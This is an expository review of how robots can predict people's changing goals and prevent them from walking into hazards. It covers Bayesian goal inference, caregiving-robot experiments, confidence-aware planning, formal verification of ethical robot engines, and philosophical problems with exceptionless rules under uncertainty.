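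Even the injury clause can be impossible to guarantee for a machine that cannot stop, though a robot that can brake is in a better position. *On the Suicidal Pedestrian Differential Game* (Exarchos, Tsiotras and Pachter, 2014) considers a vehicle that moves at constant speed and cannot turn sharply, and a pedestrian who is trying to be hit and can turn instantly. If the pedestrian is faster, they can always force a collision. Otherwise, whether they can force one depends on where the two start.

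All these games assume the worst about the person's movements, so they classify many positions as lost even though an ordinary person would come to no harm in them. For example, the robot cannot guarantee the safety of someone standing on the last safe tile, but most people there will step back.

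## Planning for a person whose goal may change

A robot could estimate how likely each person near the lava is to walk into it, instead of preparing for the worst from everybody. The usual tool is Bayesian goal inference, which assigns a probability to each place a person might be going and updates those probabilities with every step the person takes.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe it as planning in reverse. A planner starts with a goal and works out the actions, while goal inference starts with the actions and works out the goal:

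P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", P(goal) is the probability of the goal before the person moves, and P(actions | goal) is the probability that someone with that goal would move as observed. A parameter called β sets how closely people in the model keep to the best route. Detours are almost impossible when β is high and common when it is low.

Baker and colleagues begin with the example of a woman who walks down a street, stops, and runs back the other way. She may be taking an erratic route to a single destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have posted a letter and be rushing to her next errand. Only the first explanation is possible in a model that assumes her goal is fixed.

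### A chance of switching at every step

To allow for a change of mind, the program moves a little probability from each goal to the others before it takes account of a new step:

bₜ(g) ∝ P(aₜ | g) × Σ P(g | g′) · bₜ₋₁(g′)

In this formula, bₜ(g) is the probability of goal g after step t, aₜ is the step itself, and P(g | g′) is the chance that someone who was heading for g′ is now heading for g. The sum runs over all goals g′.

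Suppose a person is heading either for a safe tile or for lava. Each step points towards their current goal with probability 0.9 and towards the other with probability 0.1. If the planner assumes the goal can't change, each step multiplies the odds of the goal it points to by nine. Starting from even odds, ten steps towards the safe tile make it the favourite by about 3.5 billion to one. The person would then have to take ten steps towards the lava to bring the odds back to even.

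Now suppose there is a 5% chance of switching before each step. During a long safe walk, the probability that the person is heading for the lava settles at about 0.65% and falls no further. Allowing for a switch before the next step raises it to about 5.6%. If that step points towards the lava, the probability becomes

(0.9 × 0.056) / (0.9 × 0.056 + 0.1 × 0.944) ≈ 0.35

and a second such step raises it to about 84%. The assumed chance of switching largely determines how fast the estimate moves:

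| Chance of switching before each step | After one step towards the lava | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 35% | 84% | 97% |
| 20% | 72% | 94% | 97% |

Near the lava, waiting for two steps can leave the robot too little time. If the person turns towards the lava when they are d moves from it, and the robot sets off after their second step, it has d − 3 moves to reach the last safe tile. If d is 3, the person is already on that tile. The robot could gain a move by setting off at 35%, but someone who never changes their goal still takes one step in ten towards the lava, so over 20 steps there is an 88% chance of at least one false alarm.

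The designer also has to choose the chance that the person switches goals at each step. *Agents and Devices* (2018), which uses goal inference to define what counts as an agent, sets it to 1/(t + 1) at step t, which is 5% at step 19 and 1% at step 99. With this setting, allowing for switches makes predictions only slightly worse when none occur, but a rescue robot that used it would react more slowly to a turn towards danger the longer somebody had been walking safely. There is no obvious reason why people on long walks should be less likely to make such a turn.

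Baker and colleagues tested whether human observers reason in this way. In each of two experiments, 16 people watched dots, described to them as aliens, move through simple mazes with three marked goals. In one experiment, the observers rated how likely each goal was while the walk was in progress. In the other, they saw the whole path and judged what the alien had been aiming for at an earlier point. The table gives the correlation between their ratings and the predictions of four models:

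| Model | During the walk | Looking back |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Goal may switch | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Fixed goal, with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The model that used only the latest step did almost as well as the switching model, which is encouraging for a robot that relies on the direction a person is facing. The latest-step model failed mainly when that step fitted two goals equally well. If a dot had gone round a wall instead of through a gap that offered a short cut to goal B, observers rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, and only a model that took the earlier route into account could match their ratings.

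These are good results for a model of human judgement, but they don't show that the judgements were correct, because the dots had no real goals. They also don't provide the missing number, which is how often people change their goals. The switching chance that fitted best was 25% in the first experiment and 65% in the second, but both figures describe what the observers assumed.

With a switching model, the robot can also mistake a detour for a change of goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who plan imperfectly and replan as they go. Its program inferred goals accurately even when someone failed or had to backtrack, and it did better than Bayesian methods that didn't model this kind of planning. On the grid, it might keep the robot from treating a wrong turn as a new goal if the person corrects it,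 though the robot would still have to wait for the correction.

### Changes of mind in a shared task

Much of the recent work on changing goals concerns robots that help with a job. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) programmed a kitchen assistant for a cook who may switch recipes halfway through. They compared it with an earlier switching filter by Siddarth Jain and Brenna Argall, which they criticise for relying on a short history of actions. Chopped vegetables can go into a salad or a stew, so only some of the cook's earlier actions are still useful evidence after a switch.

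The assistant keeps several lists of past actions that might belong to the current recipe and checks them against a bank of known recipes. If no list fits any recipe, it infers that the cook has switched. It then discards past actions, starting with the most specialised, until the rest fit a recipe that also includes the newest action. To find out which recipe the cook now has in mind, it does jobs that many recipes share and leaves the distinctive ones to the cook, who reveals the goal by doing them.

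Ghose and colleagues simulated all 870 ways of switching from one of 30 recipes to another and averaged the results over three trials. One type of simulated cook made a mistake on 10% of steps. The assistant stopped making wrong guesses sooner than Jain and Argall's filter did, and it wasted fewer steps. In a small demonstration with a real robot, one of the researchers switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait. The assistant detected the change soon after yogurt went into the glass instead of the blender, while the filter performed poorly until the final step.

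The kitchen is an easy setting in which to test this. The cook and the robot take turns, and the bank contains every possible goal. The robot needs 2 to 5 seconds to choose an action, and in that time someone walking at a metre a second would cover 2 to 5 metres. Waiting for an action that reveals the person's goal is also harmless in a kitchen, but near lava the first such action may be the step that kills them.

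Two papers change parts of this design. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) also has the robot act to draw out the person's goal, and extends the idea to people who are competing with the robot. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) replaces the permanent list of goals with a set of likely goals that a robot arm redraws as the scene changes. The arm keeps re-estimating which goal the operator has in mind, and the operator can override it if it guesses wrong. This is a sensible safeguard for an assistant, but it would also let a person override a robot that was trying to rescue them.

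### Simulating every goal in view

A robot does not have to settle on one goal before it acts. Zapata, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots*, describe a wheeled robot that treats every object in a person's field of view as somewhere the person might be going. In their main scenario, someone is crossing a room towards a couch and hasn't seen a ball on the floor. The robot proceeds as follows:

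1. It lists the objects that the person could be heading for.
2. For each object, it plans the route that it would take itself if it could see only what the person sees. It can't tell how far up or down the person is looking, so it tries several angles.
3. It simulates the person walking that route in the full scene, including anything they have missed. If they hit something, it marks the intention as risky.
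4. For each risky intention, it simulates driving to each object that it can see itself, and repeats the person's walk with the robot in its new place. If the collision disappears, it makes that move.

The fourth step depends on the person noticing the robot. In the simulation, the person sees a large obstacle beside the ball and plans a route around it that also takes them past the ball. The robot discards any move it could not complete in time.

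Zapata and colleagues first ran 180 simulations, varying the positions of the robot, the ball and the person, who walked at half a metre a second. They discarded 13 runs in which the robot had detected no intention at all. In the other 167, the robot classified the danger correctly 79.64% of the time. All its errors were false alarms, and 61% of its alarms were correct. These percentages imply roughly the following counts:

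| | Robot predicted a collision | Robot predicted no collision |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs | 54 | 0 |
| Safe runs | 34 | 79 |

So the robot raised a false alarm in about 30% of the safe runs. The paper's figure is lower, at 20.35%, because it is a share of all 167 runs. Zapata and colleagues attribute the false alarms mostly to inaccurate shapes in the simulator and noise in the laser scanner that measures distances, so better hardware and models might reduce them.

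Missing none of about 54 dangers is a strong result, but with so few cases the true miss rate could still be as high as 5%. The 13 discarded runs matter too, because the robot can't protect a person whose intention it doesn't detect. It also couldn't always prevent a danger it had detected, since it found a suitable move in only about 85% of the runs in which it had detected a collision. Finding one took 0.75 seconds on average, and the robot then had to drive there.

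In the second experiment, six people steered the simulated person with a joystick, using a camera view that hid the ball. All six avoided the ball once the robot came into view. In the third, five people crossed a real room while reading a sheet of paper. A backpack was in their way, and they had been told to ignore it. Nobody had told them what the robot would do. The robot moved close to the backpack every time, and all five people were surprised to some degree but walked on to their goal.

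This method works well for a person who switches from the couch to the door, because the robot has already simulated both. It does not cover someone who decides to approach the danger, because the simulated person walks round every obstacle they can see. The robot therefore protects only people who have not noticed a danger. Zapata and colleagues also assume that people always take the risky path if there is one. In a room with many objects, that assumption could produce many more false alarms, and the robot would have to run more simulations.

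### When the goal is not on the list

The switching filter and the caregiving robot both need a list of possible goals, and people sometimes go somewhere else. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, introduced a robot that monitors how well its own model is working. It predicts a person's next action u from position x with the formula

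P(u | x) = e^(β·Q(x, u)) / Σ e^(β·Q(x, v))

where Q is the value of an action for reaching the goal in the model, and the sum covers every available action v. This is the same β as before, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its model, not as a measure of how rational the person is. The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them after every observation.

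Suppose that a person can step only towards the goal or away from it, and that a step towards it is worth one unit more. The model gives a step away a probability of about 0.005% when β is 10, and 49% when β is 0.05. A single step away is more than 10,000 times as likely under the low value, so the robot's confidence quickly falls and its forecast spreads out in all directions. Between observations, the program also evens out the probabilities of the β values slightly, so older evidence gradually counts for less, much as it does when a filter allows for a change of goal.

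Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors. The drone rejected any point on its route where the predicted chance of a collision was above 1%. They compared the adaptive version with two that kept β at 0.05 or 10:

- When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions performed about equally well.
- When people walked round a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map, the adaptive version almost always kept a safe distance. The other two came closer and also took longer to reach their destination.
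- When people visited two known goals and then returned to the start, which was not on the list, all three kept similar distances. The adaptive version finished several seconds sooner.

The third test most resembles a change of goal, and its benefit was speed, not safety. The recorded people also could not react to the drone, and each test included only one person.

The drone also had an easier task than a rescuer, because it only had to satisfy the injury clause. When it is unsure where a person is going, it can keep further away. Under the inaction clause, a forecast that spreads over every direction gives the robot no particular tile to block. It does show that the robot's earlier prediction of a safe walk is no longer reliable, so the robot could move to a guarding position near the lava. But the forecast widens only after the person has taken a surprising step, so the timing limit still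 applies.

Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) describe a much faster successor in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. Their method estimates the goal and β together and represents the forecast as many "particles", each a simulated future for the person. A graphics processor moves all the particles at once, which makes the method about 300 times as fast as an equivalent one on an ordinary processor. It produces 125 forecasts a second, and in real-world trials a robot used them to move safely among several people.

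At that rate, a person walking at a metre a second moves only 8 millimetres between forecasts, so computing time is no longer the main obstacle. The forecasts still do not allow for a change of mind, because each particle keeps the same goal and β throughout. Lu and colleagues describe the goal as a hidden state that may change, but their printed update rule includes no probability of switching. Applied as printed, the rule could be slow to shift towards a new goal after a person has walked consistently towards another for a long time.

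Other recent planners set their safety margins using past forecasting errors. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) does this with a statistical method called conformal prediction. If 95 out of 100 earlier forecasts were off by 80 centimetres or less, a place 80 centimetres from a person's predicted position counts as safe with 95% confidence. The planner recalculates its margins at every step in case people start to behave differently.

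Such margins can be no more reliable than the data used to calculate them. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that researchers often collect this data from simulations without a robot, although people react differently to robots than to one another. Its planner simulates how the crowd would respond to its latest route, recalculates the margins and plans again. Sudden turns towards a hazard raise a similar problem because they are rare, so a margin that holds for 95% of forecasts could fail for nearly all of these turns.

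Nayak and Eskandarian (2025), in *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation*, use several neural networks to forecast the same person's movement and make the planner allow for the resulting uncertainty. Their tests included pedestrians in a narrow corridor who moved differently from those in the training data. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) found that a smaller average error did not necessarily lead to better plans. Planning succeeded more often when the predicted uncertainty matched the actual errors, but the robot took longer routes. Longer routes are reasonable for a robot that is avoiding people, but they may make a robot that is trying to reach someone arrive too late.

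### Blocking, warning, asking and removing the hazard

Better prediction gives a robot a little more time, and a different intervention may need less of it. A spoken warning does not require the robot to go anywhere. Suppose a person turns d moves from the lava, the robot recognises the turn after k steps, and the person takes r more steps before they react to the warning. They stop in time if

r ≤ d − 1 − k

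This limit is the same as the one for blocking, except that the person's reaction time replaces the robot's distance. If d is 6 and k is 2, the person can take three more steps and still stop on the last safe tile, even if the robot is on the other side of the grid.

A needless warning also imposes less on a person than a needless obstruction does. In the example with a 5% switching chance, the robot could call out and start moving after the first suspicious step, when the probability is 35%, and block the way only after the second. *Proactive Computing* (2026) supports this kind of distinction. It places actions on a scale from low-risk information to high-risk physical intervention, and argues that each type needs its own standard of reliability and consent. But a warning fails if the person doesn't hear it, doesn't understand it or has stopped listening after too many false alarms.

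Current systems are not yet good at timing warnings. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) tested a robot that used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model in 20 situations that called for a warning. The robot scored 0.712 out of 1 for the outcome, and its timing was off by 4.08 seconds on average. A person moving at a metre a second covers about four metres in that time. The average does not distinguish early warnings from late ones, though, and an early one may only be annoying.

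A robot can also consider what the person already knows when deciding whether to give a warning. *MindHelper* (2026) describes a household robot that corrects a false belief, such as where an object is, only if the belief is hindering the person's task. Under the First Law, the robot would instead correct a false belief if it puts the person in danger. Someone who has seen the lava and is walking around it would then get no warning. This could remove many false alarms if the robot could tell what the person had seen.

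If a robot can ask people where they are going, it doesn't have to infer their goals, but asking isn't always practical. Ghose and colleagues give the example of a building site, where workers wear hearing protection and can't tell a robot that the plan has changed. An answer can also go out of date. A person may truthfully say they are going to the safe tile, then change their mind three steps later.

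A robot may influence a person's goal even when it stays silent. In a handover task in *Visual Proactivity* (2026), a person decides to go to one place, sees the robot moving towards another, and changes their mind. *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy With Implicit Guidance Agent* includes this possibility in planning. One of its agents assumes that people keep their goal whatever it does, another explicitly guides them to the best goal, and a third expects them to infer its goal from its movements and perhaps change their own. The caregiving robot's "blocking" also worked partly as a silent warning, because people saw it and chose another route. If a robot ignores this influence when it predicts a person's path, its own movements may cause the person to change course and make the prediction wrong.

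*Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people worked best with a robot that helped whenever it could, yet most said they would rather decide when it helped. That preference is easy to respect when the robot is fetching a tool, but harder when the person has not noticed a danger and so has no reason to ask for help.

The remaining option is to make the hazard safe before anyone approaches it, for example by covering the hole or picking up the ball. The robot then doesn't need to predict anyone's goal, and a late change of mind does no harm.

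| Intervention | What must happen in time | Cost when the person was safe | Effect of a late change of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The robot reaches the person's path | The person has to stop or go round | The robot may arrive too late |
| Warning | The person hears, understands and stops | A moment's distraction | It can work from a distance if the person has room to stop |
| Asking | The person answers before the danger is close | An interruption | The answer may be out of date |
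| Making the hazard safe | The robot finishes before anyone arrives | Work that may prove unnecessary | None, if the work is complete |

Weld and Etzioni's softbot did something similar when it copied a file to tape before deleting it. The e-puck, the NAO, the grid robot and the caregiving robot had no such option because they could not alter the hazard. In the caregiving experiment, a robot with an arm could have moved the backpack, but it would have had to recognise the backpack as a hazard before anyone walked towards it. A robot that looks for every such object would face the endless search for preventable dangers that worried Weld and Etzioni.

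## What formal verification proves about such a robot

Model checking either confirms that a stated property holds in every possible run or produces a run that breaks it, whereas an experiment shows only how a robot behaved in the runs tested. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, by Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, applies model checking to a version of the e-puck's consequence engine.

The method needs a finite number of states, which a physical arena does not have, so the model replaces the arena with a 5 by 5 grid, which Alvarez and colleagues later adapted. The hole is in the centre, and the robot and two people start in a column along one side. The robot can reach any tile in one straight move, while each person has a 50% chance of stepping towards the hole, which gives four possible outcomes per step. The checker follows one outcome to the end of the run, then goes back and tries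 the others, skipping any state it has already examined.

The checker, AJPF, works on Java programs, but the original engine was in Python. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield therefore rewrote the engine in Java as an agent program, which stores beliefs and goals explicitly so that the checker can inspect them. The prototype took less than a week. A project blog at the University of Liverpool (2014) called the work "only preliminary".

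### A filter that puts people first

The engine keeps the e-puck example's danger values (0 for safe, 4 for a collision, 10 for a fall) and filters the list of available actions A with the function

best(x, A) = {a ∈ A : H(x, a) ≤ H(x, a′) for every a′ ∈ A}

where H(x, a) is the total score of the outcomes predicted for x if the robot takes action a. In words, the function keeps the actions that are least harmful to x. The engine applies it first for people and then for the robot:

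permitted actions = best(robot, best(people, A))

If several actions remain, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal.

Suppose the robot has only three options:

| Action | Harm to people | Harm to the robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive into the hole | 0 | 10 | Permitted |
| Bump into a person | 4 | 4 | Removed by the filter for people |
| Let a person fall | 10 | 0 | Removed by the filter for people |

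The robot destroys itself to avoid a bump. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield acknowledge that their language cannot express exceptions to this order of priorities, such as letting a robot come too close to someone if that would save it from destruction. The scores also add up across people, so three collisions, totalling 12, count as worse than one fall, at 10.

### What the checker proved

One set of proofs covered the engine without the grid. The checker gave the engine four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: a person falls, a person collides with something, the robot falls, or the robot collides with something. That makes 16 combinations per action and 65,536 altogether. In all of them, the engine chose an action that it predicted would drop a person into the hole only if it predicted the same for every other action. It chose an action that would drop the robot into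 the hole only if every alternative led to a fall or to a person colliding with something.

On the grid, the checker proved that the robot always reaches its target. It also proved this property for each person:

□[(B(danger) ∧ B(path)) → □¬B(fallen)]

Here □ means "always" and B means "the robot believes". If the robot ever believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that they have fallen. (The printed formula closes its first bracket earlier, which would make the claim weaker, but the sentence explaining it supports this reading.)

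The checker could not prove that nobody falls into the hole, because one of the two people often does. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, and found that the first person never fell, while the second fell with probability 0.71875.

### Why the second person falls

The hole lies between the robot and its goal, so the robot cannot reach the goal in one straight move. It first moves to the safe tile nearest the goal, which is a far corner. This description fits a layout with the robot at (1,3), the hole at (3,3) and the goal at (5,3), where the first move might be to (5,5).

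The robot makes this move before it detects any danger, because it treats a person as endangered only when they stand next to the hole. Suppose both people then step towards the hole, to (2,4) and (2,2). The robot has a clear line from (5,5) to (2,4), but its line to (2,2) runs through the hole. It can save the first person but cannot reach the second in time.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield do not derive the figure of 0.71875, which equals 23/32, the kind of fraction that repeated 50–50 chances produce. They do explain that the victim is always the same person because the robot always picks the same corner, and they note that choosing at random among equally good tiles would have changed the result. If the two people start in mirror-image positions, a random choice of corner would give each about a 36% chance of falling, which would be fairer but would not change the expected number of falls.

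A different first move might have helped more. In the layout above, a robot that stayed at (1,3) for a turn would have had a clear line to both (2,4) and (2,2). The engine cannot find this move because it simulates one action at a time and does not check whether a harmless move now will leave only harmful ones later.

The grid robot always saved at least one person, whereas the e-puck often saved neither. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield attribute the difference mainly to the grid robot's ability to reach any tile in one step. The people in the grid also behaved differently from the e-puck's proxy humans, which had driven steadily towards the hole.

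### Right by its own beliefs

The property about danger and paths concerns what the robot believes. A robot with a covered camera would satisfy it, because it would never believe that anyone was in danger or had fallen. This hardly matters on the grid, where the simulated environment gives the robot accurate information, but the same proof for a real robot would not show whether people are safe.

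The tests with four unnamed actions need no model of a person because they cover every prediction the engine could receive, including wrong ones. They therefore provide no evidence that any prediction is right.

The results on the grid depend on a model of how people behave. In this model, people move towards the hole or stand still, and never walk away from it. According to an earlier post on the University of Liverpool (2014) blog, they keep approaching unless the robot collides with them. The engine also assumes that anyone next to the hole will fall, although the chance of falling on the next step is only 50%. If people could step round the robot, as a real person might, the model would have to be checked again, and the checker might find a run in which the first person falls too.

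### A planner, a recorder and three Laws

Bremner and colleagues (2019) extended the NAO's ethical layer and verified the part that makes the decisions. The robot's controller first proposes its usual tasks. If all of them would leave the person too close to danger, the layer calls a new planner module, which suggests three places to intercept the person: the earliest point on their path that the robot can reach in time, and two points further along.

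The 2017 version used a formula to combine everything into one score. The new decision module compares tasks in stages, first by how far each keeps the person from danger, then by how close each brings the robot to a place it has been ordered to go, and then by how safe each keeps the robot. It moves to the next stage only if two tasks tie, and it counts them as tied if both are good enough.

Two rules settle the remaining ties. If the person is far from danger, the robot prefers an interception point where it will wait longer. If the person is close to danger, it prefers a shorter walk, because a walking NAO may fall over. In one trial without these rules, the robot misjudged the walking times and met the proxy human from the side. With the rules, it was already standing in the path when the proxy human arrived, although the interception point was much nearer the danger. Bremner and colleagues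 report one representative trial for each experiment.

They also added an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It stores timestamped records of everyone's position, the options the robot evaluated, their scores and the rules applied. After an accident, an investigator could use these records to check whether the robot had ranked its options wrongly or had incorrectly predicted where the person would go.

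The checker supplied every possible result of comparing the tasks and examined which task the module chose. It checked one property for each Law. The First Law's property is that the robot picks a task that leaves the person in significant danger only if the alternative would leave them in greater danger.

| Tasks to choose from | Assumption about the comparisons | States examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
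| 2 | None | 1,192 | All three properties proved, in 43 to 52 seconds each |
| 3 | None | Too many | Bremner and colleagues stopped after a week |
| 3 | Preferences never form a circle | 1,708,076 | All three properties proved, in 64 to 76 hours each |

Each of these properties begins "if the robot has chosen this task", so a module that never chose anything would pass all three. Bremner and colleagues therefore also tried to prove that the module always chooses a task. Without the assumption in the last row, the checker soon found a counterexample. If the first task beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, the module finds no best task and selects none, which would be a serious failure under the inaction clause. The assumption is reasonable because real distances can't form such a cycle, and the proof succeeded with it in about three days.

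Bremner and colleagues consider checking three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three. But in the rescue experiments the module compared five tasks, two from the controller and three from the planner. The result probably extends to five, since the module compares tasks in pairs, but the checker did not cover that case.

### Where the person enters

The 2019 proofs do not model people. The checker passes the decision module the result "this task keeps the person further from danger". On the robot, that result comes from a simulation that the proofs don't cover. As in 2017, the simulation assumes that people walk straight to an object and stop within half a metre of the robot. It also assumes that they don't know which objects are dangerous.

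Suppose a person heading for the safe object, B, turns towards the dangerous one, A, too late for the robot to reach them. The robot always made the best choice given its beliefs, so all three properties hold throughout the run, even though the person comes to harm. The worst-case guarantees from pursuit games address this problem because they hold for every movement a person could make, but only from certain starting positions.

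Bremner and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They argue that no proof can guarantee that a robot in an unpredictable world will always act correctly, but that a proof can establish that the robot had good reasons for what it did. They also describe a way to monitor a proof's assumptions while the robot is running and react when one fails. A monitor could check whether people walk straight to an object, but it would detect a turn only after the person had begun it.

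### A correct program with the wrong rule

A robot can have accurate beliefs, follow its rules exactly and still do the wrong thing if the rules are bad. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, which Dennis and Fisher published in 2024, gives an example from their own work. They programmed a smart home with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. One condition is that a bad consequence may never be the means to a good one.

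The home had to respond to a fire in the dark. Getting people to safety was worth +10, and having the lights on was worth −1 because it used electricity. The designers expected the home to turn on the lights and order an evacuation, for a total of +9. But people could leave only if they could see, so the lights were a means to the evacuation. The principle therefore forbade the plan, and the home would not evacuate anyone.

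The program had applied the principle correctly. The team that built the system could not agree on a satisfactory solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a later effect of the lights being on, so that the bad consequence is no longer the means of escape. They argue from this case that approval from the people affected is not enough, because many people would read such rules and miss the problem.

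They propose checking two kinds of property. The first is whether the program implements its ethical theory correctly. The proofs about Asimov's Laws are of this kind and, they point out, did not test whether the Laws match what people value. The second is whether the rules give the right answer in specific scenarios. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft had to make an emergency landing, and the checker went through every combination of available sites to confirm that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available.

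The second kind of check requires somebody to know the right answer in advance. That is easy when the field is empty but harder when a person may be about to turn towards danger.

### Verification work since 2025

Recent work has found similar gaps outside robot rescue. In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi (2025) wrote rules for a care robot whose patient refuses medicine. The rules passed a check for contradictions, loops, duplicates and missing links, but comparing them with a model agreed on with medical experts showed that they omitted the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. After Dyoub and Lisi added these consequences, the revised rules passed one of the experts' two test cases. They failed the other because they gave "try again later" a strength of 0.64, and the experts required more than 0.7.

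*A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) shows how little a consistency check alone can establish. A solver confirmed that all the framework's ethical rules could be satisfied at once, but in the example it found, nobody collected or used any data. Separate tests showed that the rules blocked each violation tried and still allowed legitimate data collection.

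Other projects address weaknesses in the earlier robot proofs. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield had to rewrite their engine by hand, so the program they checked was not the one that drove the e-puck. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) presents a tool that turns a behaviour tree, a common way to organise a robot's tasks, into a formal model that engineers can both check and run on the robot. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticises ethical governors and consequence engines for judging only single actions or short plans, and proposes a running total of how far a machine's behaviour has strayed from what is acceptable. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development.

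### The case for a separate rule layer

Dennis and Fisher defend the separate layer in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*. They note that designers have to write rules because nobody can simply instruct a machine to maximise human well-being. Even a modest set of rules can be complicated. One healthcare system they discuss divides its possible situations into 13 regions, each with its own ethical considerations, which leaves plenty of room for mistakes. Writing the rules as explicit logic makes such mistakes easier to find.

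They also argue that people are entitled to an explanation. A driver may put up with a satnav that picks strange routes without explanation, but few people would accept a machine that violated their privacy and could not explain why. Bremner and colleagues add that explanations are often hard to extract from a formula that combines everything into one score, and almost impossible from a neural network.

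In Dennis and Fisher's design, an "ethical arbiter" applies the rules, while separate modules assess the evidence about matters such as safety and privacy. Engineers can then verify the arbiter's reasoning separately from the accuracy of the evidence. This makes the proofs manageable, but leaves the hardest part of a rescue, predicting what the person will do, to a module that needs its own tests. Dennis and Fisher do not claim the architecture solves any of the challenges they list. They note that the first ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed for autonomous weapons, relied on the assumption that the system could identify its targets accurately in the confusion of war.

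## Whether an exceptionless rule can be followed when outcomes are uncertain

A proof can establish that a robot chose well given its beliefs, but the First Law is worded in terms of what happens to people. Alvarez and colleagues argue that this wording does not allow for chance. If a person might turn towards danger, the robot can only choose among plans that each have some chance of saving them. A utilitarian, who judges an action by its overall good and bad effects, may accept a plan that will probably work. Alvarez and colleagues argue that probable success does not satisfy the First Law, and they expect any system built on absolute laws to have the same problem.

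Whether a robot that tried to save someone and failed has obeyed the First Law depends on what "ought" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses Frank Jackson's example of a doctor, Jill, who has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C is a complete cure and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. She ought to prescribe the cure relative to the facts, but drug A relative to her evidence, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would be better.

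Suppose a person is about to turn left or right, with equal probability, and there is lava on both sides. A robot can block one side, which has a 50% chance of saving the person, or shout a warning, which has a 90% chance. It should shout the warning. If the warning fails, the robot has broken the First Law if judged by what happened, but obeyed it if judged by the evidence it had. A program can only follow the Law in the second sense, which requires a limit on acceptable risk that the First Law doesn't give.

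### Forbidding every risk, or putting risk before everything else

The strictest answer is to forbid any risk of harm. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, objects that almost any action has some chance of being an action of almost any forbidden kind. Switching itself off wouldn't keep a robot within the rule, because the First Law also forbids allowing harm through inaction. If a person has a 3% chance of falling into a hole when the robot stands still, 2% when it calls out and 1% when it blocks the way, a ban on all risk forbids all three options and gives the robot no reason to prefer the safest.

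A rule that forbids only harm that is certain fails in the opposite way. Huemer points out that almost nothing is certain, so the rule would almost never apply. A robot could ignore someone who had a 99% chance of walking into lava.

The robot could instead minimise the chance of harm and consider everything else only to break ties. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because it works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version that scores each outcome with a pair of numbers (x, y), where x is −1 if the agent breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and y measures everything else. The expected value of x is then minus the probability of breaking the rule. If guarding the lava leaves a risk of 0.0010% and doing a day's work leaves 0.0011%, the robot must stand guard. Guarding will nearly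 always be slightly safer than working, so the robot will hardly ever work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this approach "implausibly fanatical".

The e-puck's rule also put people's safety first, but the robot still reached its goal because its danger values were coarse enough to produce ties. Bremner and colleagues created ties deliberately by treating two tasks as equal if both kept the person far enough from danger. The encyclopedia describes a similar fix from philosophy that keeps the strict ranking but ignores very small probabilities. Both fixes need a threshold below which the robot ignores risk, and any such threshold has its own difficulty.

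### Two allowed risks that exceed the limit together

Suppose the limit is 5%, and the robot is considering two actions, each with an independent 4% chance of harming someone. Each action is within the limit. The chance that at least one of them causes harm is

1 − (1 − 0.04)² = 0.0784

or 7.84%, which is over the limit. So the robot may do either action but apparently not both. Making each risk smaller only postpones the problem. At 0.1% per action, the total passes 5% on the 52nd action, which a robot that acts once a second would reach in under a minute.

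In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) used this argument against absolute moral rules in general. In their best-known case, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop a skier is to shoot them. The moral theory requires shooting a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids killing someone who does not realise the danger they are causing. Each skier has an independent probability p of being innocent in this sense, so the probability that at least one is innocent is 2p − p². If p is below the limit but 2p − p² is above it, you may shoot the first skier and you may shoot the second, but you may not shoot both.

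A defender of the limit could say that it applies to each shot separately. But a very good marksman might be able to hit both skiers with one bullet. The limit would then forbid that shot and allow two separate ones, although the same people would die.

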